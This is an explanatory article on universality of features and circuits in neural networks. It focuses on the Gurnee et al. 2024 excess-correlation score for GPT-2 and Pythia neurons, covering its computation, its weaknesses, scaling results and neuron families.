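# Universality of features and circuits across models and domains, and the Gurnee et al. 2024 universality score

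## What it means for features and circuits to be universal

Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained neural networks develop the same internal parts, even when they start from different random weights. The hypothesis belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers study a network's weights and internal signals to work out how it produces its output. Analysing even one network is a lot of work, so it matters whether the parts found in it also appear in others. People also call a part of a single network universal if it handles many kinds of input, such as several languages or both law and chemistry, rather than only one.

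### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token, every unit in a layer takes on a number called its activation. A neuron is one unit of a feed-forward layer, also called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer. It multiplies each incoming number by a learned weight, sums the results, adds a constant and passes the total through a fixed function that leaves large positive totals nearly unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) describes a neuron that activates when the previous token contains a comma and hardly ever otherwise.

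A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. "The previous token contains a comma" is a feature, and here a single neuron represents it. Often no single neuron represents a feature, so researchers look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of many units. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen", which suggests that some direction among these numbers represents gender.

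A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced several circuits in the image classifier InceptionV1. In one, a neuron detects cars by combining features from earlier layers that detect windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part.

The same network also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so it responds to these separately rather than to some subtle property that cats and cars share. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Language models have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations,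 English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible pairs of meanings, so nobody can interpret it as a connection between any one pair.

A leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Directions in a pentagon overlap,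 so an active feature also produces a faint signal for its neighbours, but rare features seldom occur together and the network's nonlinear step can filter out faint signals. Larger spaces have far more room for superposition, because *n* dimensions hold only *n* directions at exact right angles but a number exponential in *n* at nearly right angles. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks. InceptionV1 offers a suggestive example, because one layer after the car neuron, the car feature reappears spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

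To undo superposition, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. It rewrites the list of activations **x** at a given token as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **b** is a constant, **d**ᵢ is the direction of dictionary entry *i*, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is the activation of that entry, which is never negative. Training penalises reconstruction errors and large totals of the *f*ᵢ, so that most of them are zero at any one token. An SAE feature is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction and activations. Bricken and colleagues rewrote 512 neurons as 4,096 features in their main run, and also trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 entries. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and two SAEs trained on the same model may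 learn different entries.

The definition of "feature" is therefore somewhat unsettled. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and leaned towards defining a feature as a property that any sufficiently large network will reliably devote a neuron to. They admitted that this is a little circular, and it also makes the universality of features true more or less by definition. Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by choosing the unit of comparison in advance, either a neuron or an SAE feature, and then looking for its counterpart in another network.

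### From convergent learning to universality

Li, Yosinski and colleagues studied the question in *Convergent Learning* (2015), before this vocabulary existed. They observed that networks with different random starting points often perform equally well, and asked whether the networks do so with the same features. They trained four copies of one image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the seed, which sets the random starting point. The four reached almost identical accuracies, between 58.65% and 58.84%.

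Li and colleagues matched each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, 83% of units had a match with a correlation above 0.5. The share fell to 63% in the second layer, 37% in the third and 8% in the fourth, then rose to 25% in the fifth. So some features recur reliably, but many have no close match in any single unit of the other network.

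Li and colleagues then loosened the test by letting a weighted sum of several units in one network predict a unit in the other. In the first layer, fewer than five units were enough on average, with some loss of accuracy. They interpreted this to mean that small groups of units in the two networks represent the same information but divide it differently among individual units. From the third layer upwards, predictions were poor even when every unit was available. They could not tell whether the deeper features were specific to each network or whether their mapping had failed to find the correspondence.

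Five years later, Olah and colleagues turned this line of work into a general thesis. *Zoom In* makes three claims about neural networks: features are the fundamental unit and correspond to directions, weights connect features into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The third claim, universality, goes well beyond the work of Li and colleagues, who had compared units but not the connections between them, and only in networks that differed by seed. The essay presents all three claims as speculative and models them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which proved badly wrong.

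The evidence for universality in 2020 was thin, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and units that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other in four families of image classifier. A couple of such low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They also explained why correlations of the kind Li and colleagues had measured would not establish universality. A detector of fur and a detector of dogs will correlate strongly because fur and dogs tend to appear in the same pictures, though they are different features. A proper demonstration would characterise a feature in several networks and then show that the same pattern of weights produces it in each. That standard is demanding, and Gurnee and colleagues went back to correlation, which a computer can calculate for millions of pairs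 without anyone having to understand either unit.

A good deal of research strategy depends on whether universality holds. If it holds in a strong form, Olah and colleagues suggest, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new network. Gurnee and colleagues extend the idea to a table of circuits that software could consult automatically. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, add that lessons from small networks, which are much easier to analyze, would transfer to the large ones people use.

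If universality is mostly false, work on one model's circuits loses its value when the next model arrives. Olah and colleagues would then concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society "and hope they stop changing every year". Chughtai and colleagues would focus on automated methods that can interpret each model afresh. Universality could also hold in a weaker form. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which the same features and circuits arise in all similarly trained models, from weak universality, in which models share underlying principles but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Under weak universality, a researcher who has understood one network knows what sort of thing to look for in another, but still has to find the particular features and circuits that implement it.

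### What can be the same, and what can differ

Two networks can resemble each other at several levels. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four.

| Sense of universality | What the networks share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The same outputs for the same inputs | Two language models predict the same next tokens |
| Algorithmic | The same steps of computation | Every model trained to sort strings learns the same sorting procedure |
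| Representational | The same information in their activations | Every model represents how far into the text a token stands |
| Implementation | Individual components with the same specialised role | Every model has a neuron that activates on French text |

Two models can match in some of function, algorithm, representation and implementation without matching in all four. For example, two models may both sort every list correctly, one by merging shorter lists and the other by inserting items one at a time, so that they share a function but not an algorithm. The first-layer results of Li and colleagues seem to show shared representation with only partly shared implementation, because groups of units matched better than individual units did. Each kind of match is also a matter of degree. Gurnee and colleagues mainly study implementation, down to the single neuron. This is a strict test, because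 two networks can fail it and still hold all the same information.

Anyone claiming universality also needs to state what varied between the networks. The model can vary in seed, size, architecture or settings such as the learning rate. The data can vary in amount, order or content, and the training procedure can vary in its loss function, optimiser or later fine-tuning, among other things. Gurnee and colleagues changed only the seed, assuming this was the smallest possible change, and hoped to get a rough ceiling on the similarity to expect under larger changes. The assumption is reasonable but not guaranteed to hold. If larger networks have cleaner neurons dedicated to their features, as Elhage and colleagues hoped, then two large networks could match better than two small ones.

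Models with different architectures can lack the shared units needed for a comparison. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared a transformer, the usual design for language models, with Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state. They compared SAE features because Mamba has hardly any counterpart to MLP neurons. They also point out that models with different architectures necessarily differ in their random initialization too, and that each model needs its own SAE. Any of these differences could cause a low match, so one has to measure the effects of the seed and the SAE separately before attributing it to the architecture.

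### Models and domains

Olah and colleagues wrote of features that form "across models and tasks", and Wang and colleagues list languages and modalities (such as text and images) among the aspects of universality. These descriptions cover two different comparisons. Comparing networks trained on different tasks tests universality across models, because they are still different networks. Generality across domains can be tested within a single network, for example by checking whether it uses the same feature for French and Korean.

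A neuron can be universal across models and still serve only one domain. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that activates in medical text, such as abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, but not elsewhere. They count it as universal because it has close counterparts in models trained from other seeds. A feature could also span many domains without appearing in other models. For example, one network might represent "opposite of" with a single feature for ten languages, while another trained from a different seed uses ten separate features.

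Researchers test universality by running the same text through two models, and generality by running different kinds of text through one. A universality test can hide a failure of generality. If a neuron in one model and a neuron in the other agree closely on English but not at all on Korean, they will still correlate highly over text that is nearly all English, and the match will look complete.

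### Correlation

The standard measure of whether two neurons respond to the same inputs is the Pearson correlation. Run both networks over the same long text and write down the activation of neuron *i* in one network and neuron *j* in the other at every token. This gives two lists of numbers, **v**ⁱ and **v**ʲ, with means μᵢ and μⱼ and standard deviations σᵢ and σⱼ. The correlation is

$$\rho_{i,j} = \frac{1}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(v^i_t - \mu_i\right)\left(v^j_t - \mu_j\right)$$

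where *T* is the number of tokens in the text and *t* counts through them, so that the sum divided by *T* is an average over all tokens. At each token one asks how far each neuron is above or below its own mean, and multiplies the two differences. The product is positive when both neurons are above their means or both below, and negative when they disagree. Averaging the products and dividing by the standard deviations gives a number between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means that the neurons rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other by a straight line.

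Suppose two neurons from different networks have activations 0, 0, 0, 4 and 0, 0, 0, 2 on a text of four tokens. Their correlation is exactly 1, because dividing by the standard deviations removes the difference in scale. Li and colleagues give this as their reason for using correlation. Now suppose the second neuron is polysemantic and also responds to the third token, with activations 0, 0, 2, 2. The correlation drops to 0.58, although the second neuron still responds to everything the first does. A low correlation may therefore mean that a feature is missing from the other network, or only that it shares a neuron there with another feature.

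Because correlation might miss nonlinear relationships, Li and colleagues repeated their matching with mutual information, a more general measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. A more practical limit is that two language models must split text into the same tokens to be compared this way. Gurnee and colleagues name this as an obstacle to comparing different model families.

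### Order and rotation

Correlation can be used to compare two neurons, but we first have to choose which two. Neuron 12 of one network has no particular relation to neuron 12 of another, because shuffling the neurons of a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. This is the permutation problem. Li and colleagues addressed it by searching for matches in two ways. They found the best partner for each unit, allowing several units to share the same one, and they also computed the best one-to-one pairing of the whole layer. The two methods agreed for most units. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one pairing was often much worse, perhaps because one network used six units for a job that the other did with five, leaving the sixth without a partner.

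Rotation is harder to deal with. Suppose two units in one network carry features A and B, which vary equally and independently, while two units in another network carry (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. Turning the axes by 45 degrees recovers A and B exactly, yet neither unit in the second network correlates with A above 0.71. If that network instead spreads A evenly over 100 units in this way, the best correlation falls to 0.1. A search for matching units would then find nothing in common between the networks.

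Whether this is a real danger depends on the layer. Elhage and colleagues observe that you can apply any invertible linear transformation to a word embedding, undo it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model, so the embedding's individual axes have no special meaning. An MLP layer applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, so rotating the activations before that step generally changes what the network computes, even if the following weights undo the rotation, though reordering the neurons does not. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. Features therefore have some tendency to align with individual neurons, though superposition may still prevent this.

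Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that a measure of similarity between whole layers should ignore rotations and reflections, since these leave all distances between inputs unchanged. Reordering the neurons is a special case of these transformations, so such a measure also ignores neuron order. They advise against a measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation, because it would give the same score to any two layers with at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, whatever the layers represented, provided that the activations are linearly independent.

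A measure that ignores rotation can show that two layers hold similar information, but it cannot show that a particular neuron in one layer has a counterpart in the other. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find such counterparts, so they kept the axes and used rotation as a baseline. Their score, the excess correlation, compares a neuron's best match among the real neurons of other models with its best match after a random matrix has mixed those neurons together.

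## How the Gurnee et al. 2024 universality score is computed

Gurnee and colleagues call their universality score "excess correlation" and calculate it separately for each neuron in a model.

### The models and the text

Gurnee and colleagues used a replication of GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Stanford researchers had trained five copies of GPT2-small and five of GPT2-medium, labeled a to e. Copies of the same size shared training data but started from different seeds. GPT2-small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons (36,864 in total), and GPT2-medium has 24 layers of 4,096 (98,304 in total). Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M, an EleutherAI model with the same number of layers and neurons as GPT2-small.

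Every model processed the same 100 million tokens from the test set of the Pile, a large text collection that includes web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The tokens were in sequences of up to 512. The correlations cover all tokens except padding, line breaks and the marker that opens each sequence. Many neurons respond strongly to that marker, so including it would probably have made them correlate with one another because of a single uninformative token.

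Storing all the activations would be impractical, since those of one GPT2-medium model would fill about 39 terabytes at four bytes per number. (Gurnee and colleagues put the total for two models at 36 petabytes, which appears to be an error.) But a correlation depends only on a few running totals: the sum of each neuron's activations, the sum of their squares, and the sum of the products for each pair of neurons. A program can update these sums after each batch of text and then discard the activations. The only large object it has to keep is the table of sums of products, which for two GPT2-medium models has about 9.7 billion entries, one for each pair of neurons.

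### From correlations to a score

Gurnee and colleagues calculated the correlation between neuron *i* in model a and every neuron in every layer of model b, and kept the highest value. They repeated this with models c, d and e, which gave four maximum correlations, one for each of the other models.

A best match is hard to interpret on its own, because a search through 98,304 candidates is likely to find something fairly similar. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a second search, through candidates that contain the same information but are no longer individual neurons. The activations in one layer of a sibling form a matrix **V**, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. The researchers multiplied **V** by a square matrix **R** of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Each row of **RV** is a randomly weighted mixture of all the neurons in the layer, and there are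 as many mixtures as neurons. In thousands of dimensions, the rows of **R** are nearly at right angles and nearly equal in length, so the multiplication is roughly a rotation. The highest correlation between neuron *i* and any mixture is the rotated baseline for that sibling.

The score is the average difference between the best match and the rotated baseline:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m \in \{b,c,d,e\}}\left(P_{i,m} - Q_{i,m}\right), \qquad P_{i,m} = \max_{j}\,\rho(i,j), \qquad Q_{i,m} = \max_{k}\,\rho(i,k)$$

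Here ϱᵢ is the score of neuron *i* in model *a*, and the sum runs over the four sibling models *m*. *P*, the best match, is the highest correlation ρ between neuron *i* and any neuron *j* of model *m*. *Q*, the rotated baseline, is the highest correlation between neuron *i* and any mixture *k* of that model's neurons. A neuron is universal if ϱᵢ is greater than 0.5.

Here is an invented example.

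| Sibling | Best match among neurons | Best match among mixtures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| c | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| d | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| e | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.795 | 0.245 | 0.55 |

This neuron scores 0.55 and counts as universal. A second invented neuron has a best match of 0.90 and a baseline of 0.45 in every sibling. It scores 0.45, so it isn't universal, even though it matches its counterparts more closely than the neuron in the table matches its own.

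A high baseline suggests that a signal runs through much of the layer, so subtracting the baseline penalises neurons that follow such a signal. In an idealised GPT2-medium layer, where all 4,096 neurons vary equally and independently and one perfectly matches neuron *i*, any mixture contains only a trace of the matching neuron. The best of 4,096 mixtures would correlate with neuron *i* at about 0.06. If 40 neurons in the layer carried the same signal, the figure would be about 0.34, and if 400 did, about 0.76. With 400 copies, even a perfect match would therefore score only 0.24. The excess correlation thus reflects both whether the sibling models have a feature and how concentrated it is in individual neurons. If features had no tendency to line up with individual neurons, real neurons would match about as well as mixtures do, and scores would be close to zero.

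### How many neurons pass

Only a small share of neurons pass the cut-off in any of the three models that Gurnee and colleagues scored. The counts marked "about" are calculated from the corresponding percentages.

| Model | Trained on | Neurons | Universal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small-a | OpenWebText | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| GPT2-medium-a | OpenWebText | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.23% or 1.27% |
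| Pythia-160M | The Pile | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

GPT2-medium has two shares because Gurnee and colleagues report 1.23%, but their count of 1,253 neurons works out to 1.27%. The reported percentage and the count both appear in the January 2024 preprint and in the version published that June in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The difference is about 44 neurons and affects none of the conclusions.

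Because the score is an average over four siblings, a neuron could pass without having a counterpart in all of them. For example, a neuron whose best matches were 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.20, with baselines of 0.20 throughout, would score 0.525 despite having no counterpart in the fourth sibling. To check for this, Gurnee and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest of each neuron's four best matches. The gap averaged 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over universal neurons, compared with 0.70 in the example. With an average of 0.105, at most 15% of universal neurons could have a gap that large, and the true share is probably far lower. Most universal neurons therefore seem to have counterparts in all four siblings.

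One can also score each sibling separately, as *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) did on 5 million tokens with the same five GPT2-small models. Three quarters of the way through training, 5.71% of neurons on average passed the 0.5 cut-off. This is of the same order as 4.16%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the amount of text and the stage of training also differ.

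Although the search covered every layer, the best match for a neuron in GPT2-medium-a was disproportionately often at about the same depth in the siblings. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that neurons perform computations specific to their depth. It is also mild evidence that the matches aren't accidents, but neurons at the same depth probably have similar statistics anyway, which would make even accidental matches more likely to fall at similar depths. Because of this pattern, future studies of larger models could search only neighbouring layers and save most of the computation.

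### Weaknesses of the score

The most obvious weakness is the cut-off of 0.5. The score is continuous, with no natural break at that value, and Gurnee and colleagues write that there is "no principled threshold at which a neuron should be deemed universal". Nandan and colleagues found that lowering the cut-off to 0.4 roughly doubles the share of universal neurons. The reported "1–5%" is therefore best read as the share of neurons scoring above 0.5, not the share that have counterparts in other models. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) avoids a cut-off by giving each dimension of a vision model a graded score.

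Taking the maximum over many candidates raises the best correlation found, but random noise contributes very little to this. If two neurons were unrelated and the 100 million tokens were independent, their measured correlation would typically be about 0.0001, and the largest of 98,304 such values would stay below 0.001. Tokens in running text are not independent, so the real figure is higher, but noise is unlikely to produce anything near 0.5. The larger risk is that a big pool contains neurons for related but different features. If one model has a neuron for French and another has only a neuron for Romance languages in general, the two will correlate quite well, much like the fur and dog detectors that worried Olah and colleagues.

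The rotated baseline only partly corrects for this. It takes a maximum over the same number of candidates, but each candidate is a mixture of thousands of neurons, which varies more smoothly across tokens than a neuron that responds to one specific thing. Such a neuron is close to zero on most tokens and large on a few, so a pool of real neurons offers more opportunities for a close but wrong match than a pool of mixtures. The baseline is good evidence that the individual neurons matter, but weaker evidence that two matched neurons represent exactly the same feature.

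As another control, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran their own matching procedure on untrained networks and found very few matches. Architecture alone is therefore unlikely to produce the matches they found in trained networks, though this control doesn't address near misses either.

The matching rule also allows several neurons to share one partner. Suppose model a has five neurons for the word "an" and each sibling has one. All five will match that one neuron, and all five may count as universal. This could matter because Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many universal neurons seemed to duplicate one another, although very few had nearly identical weights. Dravid and colleagues avoid the problem by counting a pair only when each neuron is the other's best match, so only one of the five neurons for "an"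 could have a partner in any given sibling. However, their rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can be each other's best match without being very similar.

Strong negative correlations don't count toward the score, because the formula takes the highest correlation, not the one furthest from zero. If a neuron in one model tends to be high when a neuron in another is low, with a correlation of −0.95, the two carry almost the same information, but the search won't match them. It is unclear how often this happens, though exact opposites are probably rare because the activation function in each MLP neuron flattens negative inputs and keeps positive ones.

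The mix of text strongly affects the correlation. Suppose a neuron in model a responds to legal citations, which make up 1% of tokens, and a neuron in model b responds equally strongly to legal citations and chess notation. If chess notation makes up 0.1% of the text, the correlation is 0.95. At 1% it is 0.70, and at 4% it is 0.44. Researchers using different collections of text could therefore disagree about whether the same two neurons are close counterparts. In the real experiment, the Pile was the training data for Pythia-160M but not for the GPT-2 models, which were trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. This is one reason to be cautious when comparing the models' percentages.

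Because the score is based on correlation, it also requires models that split text into the same tokens. Dravid and colleagues avoid this requirement by cutting the text only where both models have a token boundary, then averaging each neuron's activation over the tokens in each piece. If one model splits "unhappiness" into "un", "happi" and "ness" and another into "un" and "happiness", the shared pieces are "un" and "happiness", and the first model's activations on "happi" and "ness" are averaged. This allows comparisons between models from entirely different families, but the averaging loses some detail within words.

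Finally, two neurons can activate on the same tokens but have different effects. A neuron's activation depends on its incoming weights, while its effect depends on its outgoing weights, which are not used to compute the score. In GPT2-medium, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that lower the probability that the next token is a year, yet activate much more often when it is a year. Other neurons raise that probability, presumably on many of the same tokens, so two neurons with opposite effects could be highly correlated. A high score is evidence that two neurons detect the same thing, but showing that they have the same effect requires examining their outgoing weights or intervening on the neurons.

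### Whether larger models have fewer universal neurons

The share of universal neurons falls from 4.16% in GPT2-small to about 1.25% in GPT2-medium. Gurnee and colleagues raise the possibility that universality declines as models grow, and note that this would fit a 2023 finding by Steven Bills and colleagues that larger models have fewer neurons with good explanations in plain language. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open, and Pythia-160M is a strong reason to do so. It has exactly as many neurons as GPT2-small and should have a similar share if size were decisive, but its share is 1.26%, almost the same as GPT2-medium's.

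Pythia-160M differs from GPT2-small in other ways, including its training data, how it encodes position, and its lack of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Both GPT-2 models used dropout at the same rate, so it can't explain the gap between them. GPT2-small also has more neurons with similar weights than the other two models. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as an outlier and don't claim to know why. Two sizes of GPT-2 are too few to show whether the gap reflects a trend with size or one unusual model.

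Dravid and colleagues provide much better evidence on size. They compared models from four families, Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5, with between roughly 100 million and 30 billion parameters. At each size they took a model from one family and a model of similar size from another, ran about 10 million tokens from the Pile through both, and counted the neurons that were each other's best match. The counts closely followed a power law,

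$$|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

where |𝓡| is the number of matched pairs, *x* is the average number of neurons in the two models, *c* is a constant and α lies between about 0.5 and 0.7. Since α is below 1, larger models share more neurons in absolute terms but a smaller fraction of the total. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many matches, so the matched fraction would fall by about 60%.

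Dravid and colleagues explain this with a simple model of competition for neurons. They rank features by importance and assume that the importance of the feature at rank *r* is proportional to *r* to the power −β, with β greater than 1. A score *s*ᵣ measures how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature from others. They also assume that improving *s*ᵣ has diminishing returns and that the total isolation a network can achieve grows in proportion to its number of neurons *N*. The best allocation then isolates features down to a certain rank and leaves the rest in superposition. As *N* grows, some of the extra capacity goes to isolating new features and some to isolating important features more cleanly, so the number of features clean enough to match across models grows only as *N* to the power 1/β. The fitted exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. The account is plausible,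 but it assumes the distribution of importance, and Dravid and colleagues have not derived it from how networks train.

Their results support the idea that the shared fraction shrinks with size, but they don't explain the drop that Gurnee and colleagues saw. GPT2-medium has 2.67 times as many neurons as GPT2-small. With exponents between 0.5 and 0.7, the share should have fallen from 4.16% to between 2.5% and 3.1%, and the number of universal neurons should have risen by 60% to 100%. Instead, the share fell to about 1.25% and the number fell from about 1,530 to 1,253. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different matching rules, and Dravid and colleagues compared different model families while Gurnee and colleagues compared seeds. Still, it suggests that size alone doesn't account for GPT2-small's higher share.

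### Whether neurons are the right unit

In the preprint, Gurnee and colleagues conclude that their low percentages are further evidence that "individual neurons are not the appropriate unit of analysis for most network behaviours". Sibling models share an architecture and training data, so whatever is essential to their shared behaviour ought to recur in all of them. If at least 95% of neurons have no close counterpart in the siblings, most of what the models have in common must lie outside matching single neurons, for example in directions that are spread over many neurons, differently in each model. Superposition would produce this pattern. It would also fit the finding of Li and colleagues that small groups of units in image classifiers correspond better than single units do.

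The conclusion is reasonable, but the percentages alone don't establish it. The cut-off is arbitrary, and a neuron that scores 0.4 may still have a recognisable counterpart. A neuron can also be a useful unit for explaining one model even if no model trained from a different seed has the same neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which suggests that researchers shouldn't give up on neurons too quickly. The journal version omits the earlier sentence about the appropriate unit. There, Gurnee and colleagues say only that about 1–5% of neurons pass a certain threshold, and they acknowledge that focusing on these neurons leaves out the vast majority of what the network computes.

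## What the universal neurons in GPT-2 respond to and do

A high universality score means that a neuron has close counterparts in sibling models, but it doesn't measure what the neuron detects. Gurnee and colleagues expected universal neurons to be less polysemantic than the rest. This is plausible, because a neuron with five unrelated meanings would match closely only if training happened to combine the same five in every sibling model.

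### The statistical profile

Gurnee and colleagues compared universal neurons with other neurons in the same layer, using summary statistics of their weights and pre-activations. A neuron's pre-activation is its value before the nonlinear function is applied. In GPT2-small-a, GPT2-medium-a and Pythia-160M, universal neurons tend to have large weights and a large negative bias, the constant added to a neuron's weighted inputs. This bias keeps the pre-activation below zero on most tokens, so the neurons activate rarely, but their strongest activations are very strong.

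Two statistics describe this pattern. Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of its spread comes from extreme values. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, and non-universal neurons are usually close to both. Universal neurons have much higher values. For comparison, a neuron with a value of 0 on 99% of tokens and 10 on the remaining 1% would have a skew of about 9.8 and a kurtosis of about 98.

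Universal neurons seldom activate, as expected of neurons with a single meaning, since most specific properties, such as belonging to a medical text, are absent from most tokens. The activations of a neuron that adds up small contributions from many independent features would instead have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Universal neurons' large weights suggest that they are also useful, because GPT-2 was trained with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights unless they reduce prediction error enough to offset it.

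A neuron that activates rarely and strongly doesn't necessarily have a single meaning, since it could be responding to three rare and unrelated things. The universality score may also be biased toward such neurons, because random mixtures of neurons vary too smoothly to match them closely, which probably lowers their rotated baselines.

Neurons that activate on most tokens have low scores and lie mainly in the first quarter of the network. Almost all of them have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so each one tends to reduce the signal that activates it. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the results they don't fully understand.

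### Families of neurons

After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests to label them. Each test divides all tokens into those that have some property and those that don't. Some properties came from the vocabulary, such as containing a digit, and others from spaCy, a program that analyses grammar. The test then measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the property explains:

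$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(\mathbf{v})}$$

Here **v** is the list of the neuron's activations, *y* is 1 for tokens with the property and 0 for the others, β is the share of tokens with the property, and σ² is the variance. The numerator is the variance that remains within the two groups.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on every token with the property and 0 on all others. The activation doesn't vary within either group, so the measure is 1. Now suppose the property covers 1% of tokens, and the neuron also has an activation of 4 on another, unrelated 1%. The measure falls to 0.49. It equals the square of the correlation between activation and property, so a second meaning lowers it if that meaning is common enough.

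The tests and manual inspection produced these main families, with layers numbered from 0.

| Family | What activates the neurons | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | The most common family, mostly in the first two layers |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | Universal neurons exist for 18 of the 26 English letters |
| Previous token | A property of the token before the current one | Most often in layers 4 to 6 |
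| Position | How far into the text a token stands | Concentrated in layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms | Not concentrated in any part of the network |
| Semantic | A topic, concept or kind of text | Examples include places in Canada, places in Japan and non-English text |

Unigram neurons are surprising because GPT-2 already has a separate embedding for every token. Neurons for the same unigram can respond differently depending on where it appears. Several respond to "an", for example, but they differ in how strongly they respond when it is a whole word, when it begins a longer word such as "anagram", and when it falls inside a word such as "gigantism". Gurnee and colleagues interpret unigram neurons as an extended embedding, which holds information about a token that the original embedding has no room for. Position neurons are similarly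 surprising, because GPT-2 also learns an embedding for each position.

Gurnee and colleagues discovered the previous-token family after coming across the neuron that activates after a comma by chance. They reran their unigram tests with every label shifted by one token and found many more. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, can also carry information about the previous token. This overlap complicates ablation, in which researchers disable a component and measure the effect, because another path may supply the same information.

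Some universal neurons appear to be duplicates, including 105 that respond to the marker that opens each sequence. Because their weights usually differ, Gurnee and colleagues favour two explanations. The neurons may detect the same feature with partly independent errors, which makes their combined signal more reliable. Or they may all respond to one common feature while each also responds to different rare ones. In the second case, some universal neurons are polysemantic, but their other features occur too rarely to reduce the correlation much.

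It is therefore uncertain how many universal neurons have a clear meaning. Gurnee and colleagues say that they "usually have clear interpretations", but describe their neuron families as a partial taxonomy. Topics were especially hard to test for. The researchers used the Pile's labels for the source of each text and topics that a statistical model had grouped and they had named by hand, and they expected to miss many interpretable neurons. They also report the families only for neurons above the cut-off. Applying the same tests to a sample below it would show whether universal neurons are easier to interpret than others.

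### Effects on the next token

A neuron's output weights give a better idea of what it does than its activations, which show what it detects. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token. After the last layer, the model normalises this list and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Multiplying a neuron's output weights directly by the unembedding matrix gives its approximate effect on each logit.

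Gurnee and colleagues found three common patterns among these effects. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and leave most others nearly unchanged. Suppression neurons instead lower the logits of a related set, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons split most of the vocabulary into two groups, such as tokens that begin with a space and tokens that don't, and raise the logits of one group while lowering those of the other. A program can detect these patterns from the distribution of effects, which has high kurtosis and positive skew for prediction neurons, high kurtosis and negative skew for suppression neurons, and high variance for partition neurons.

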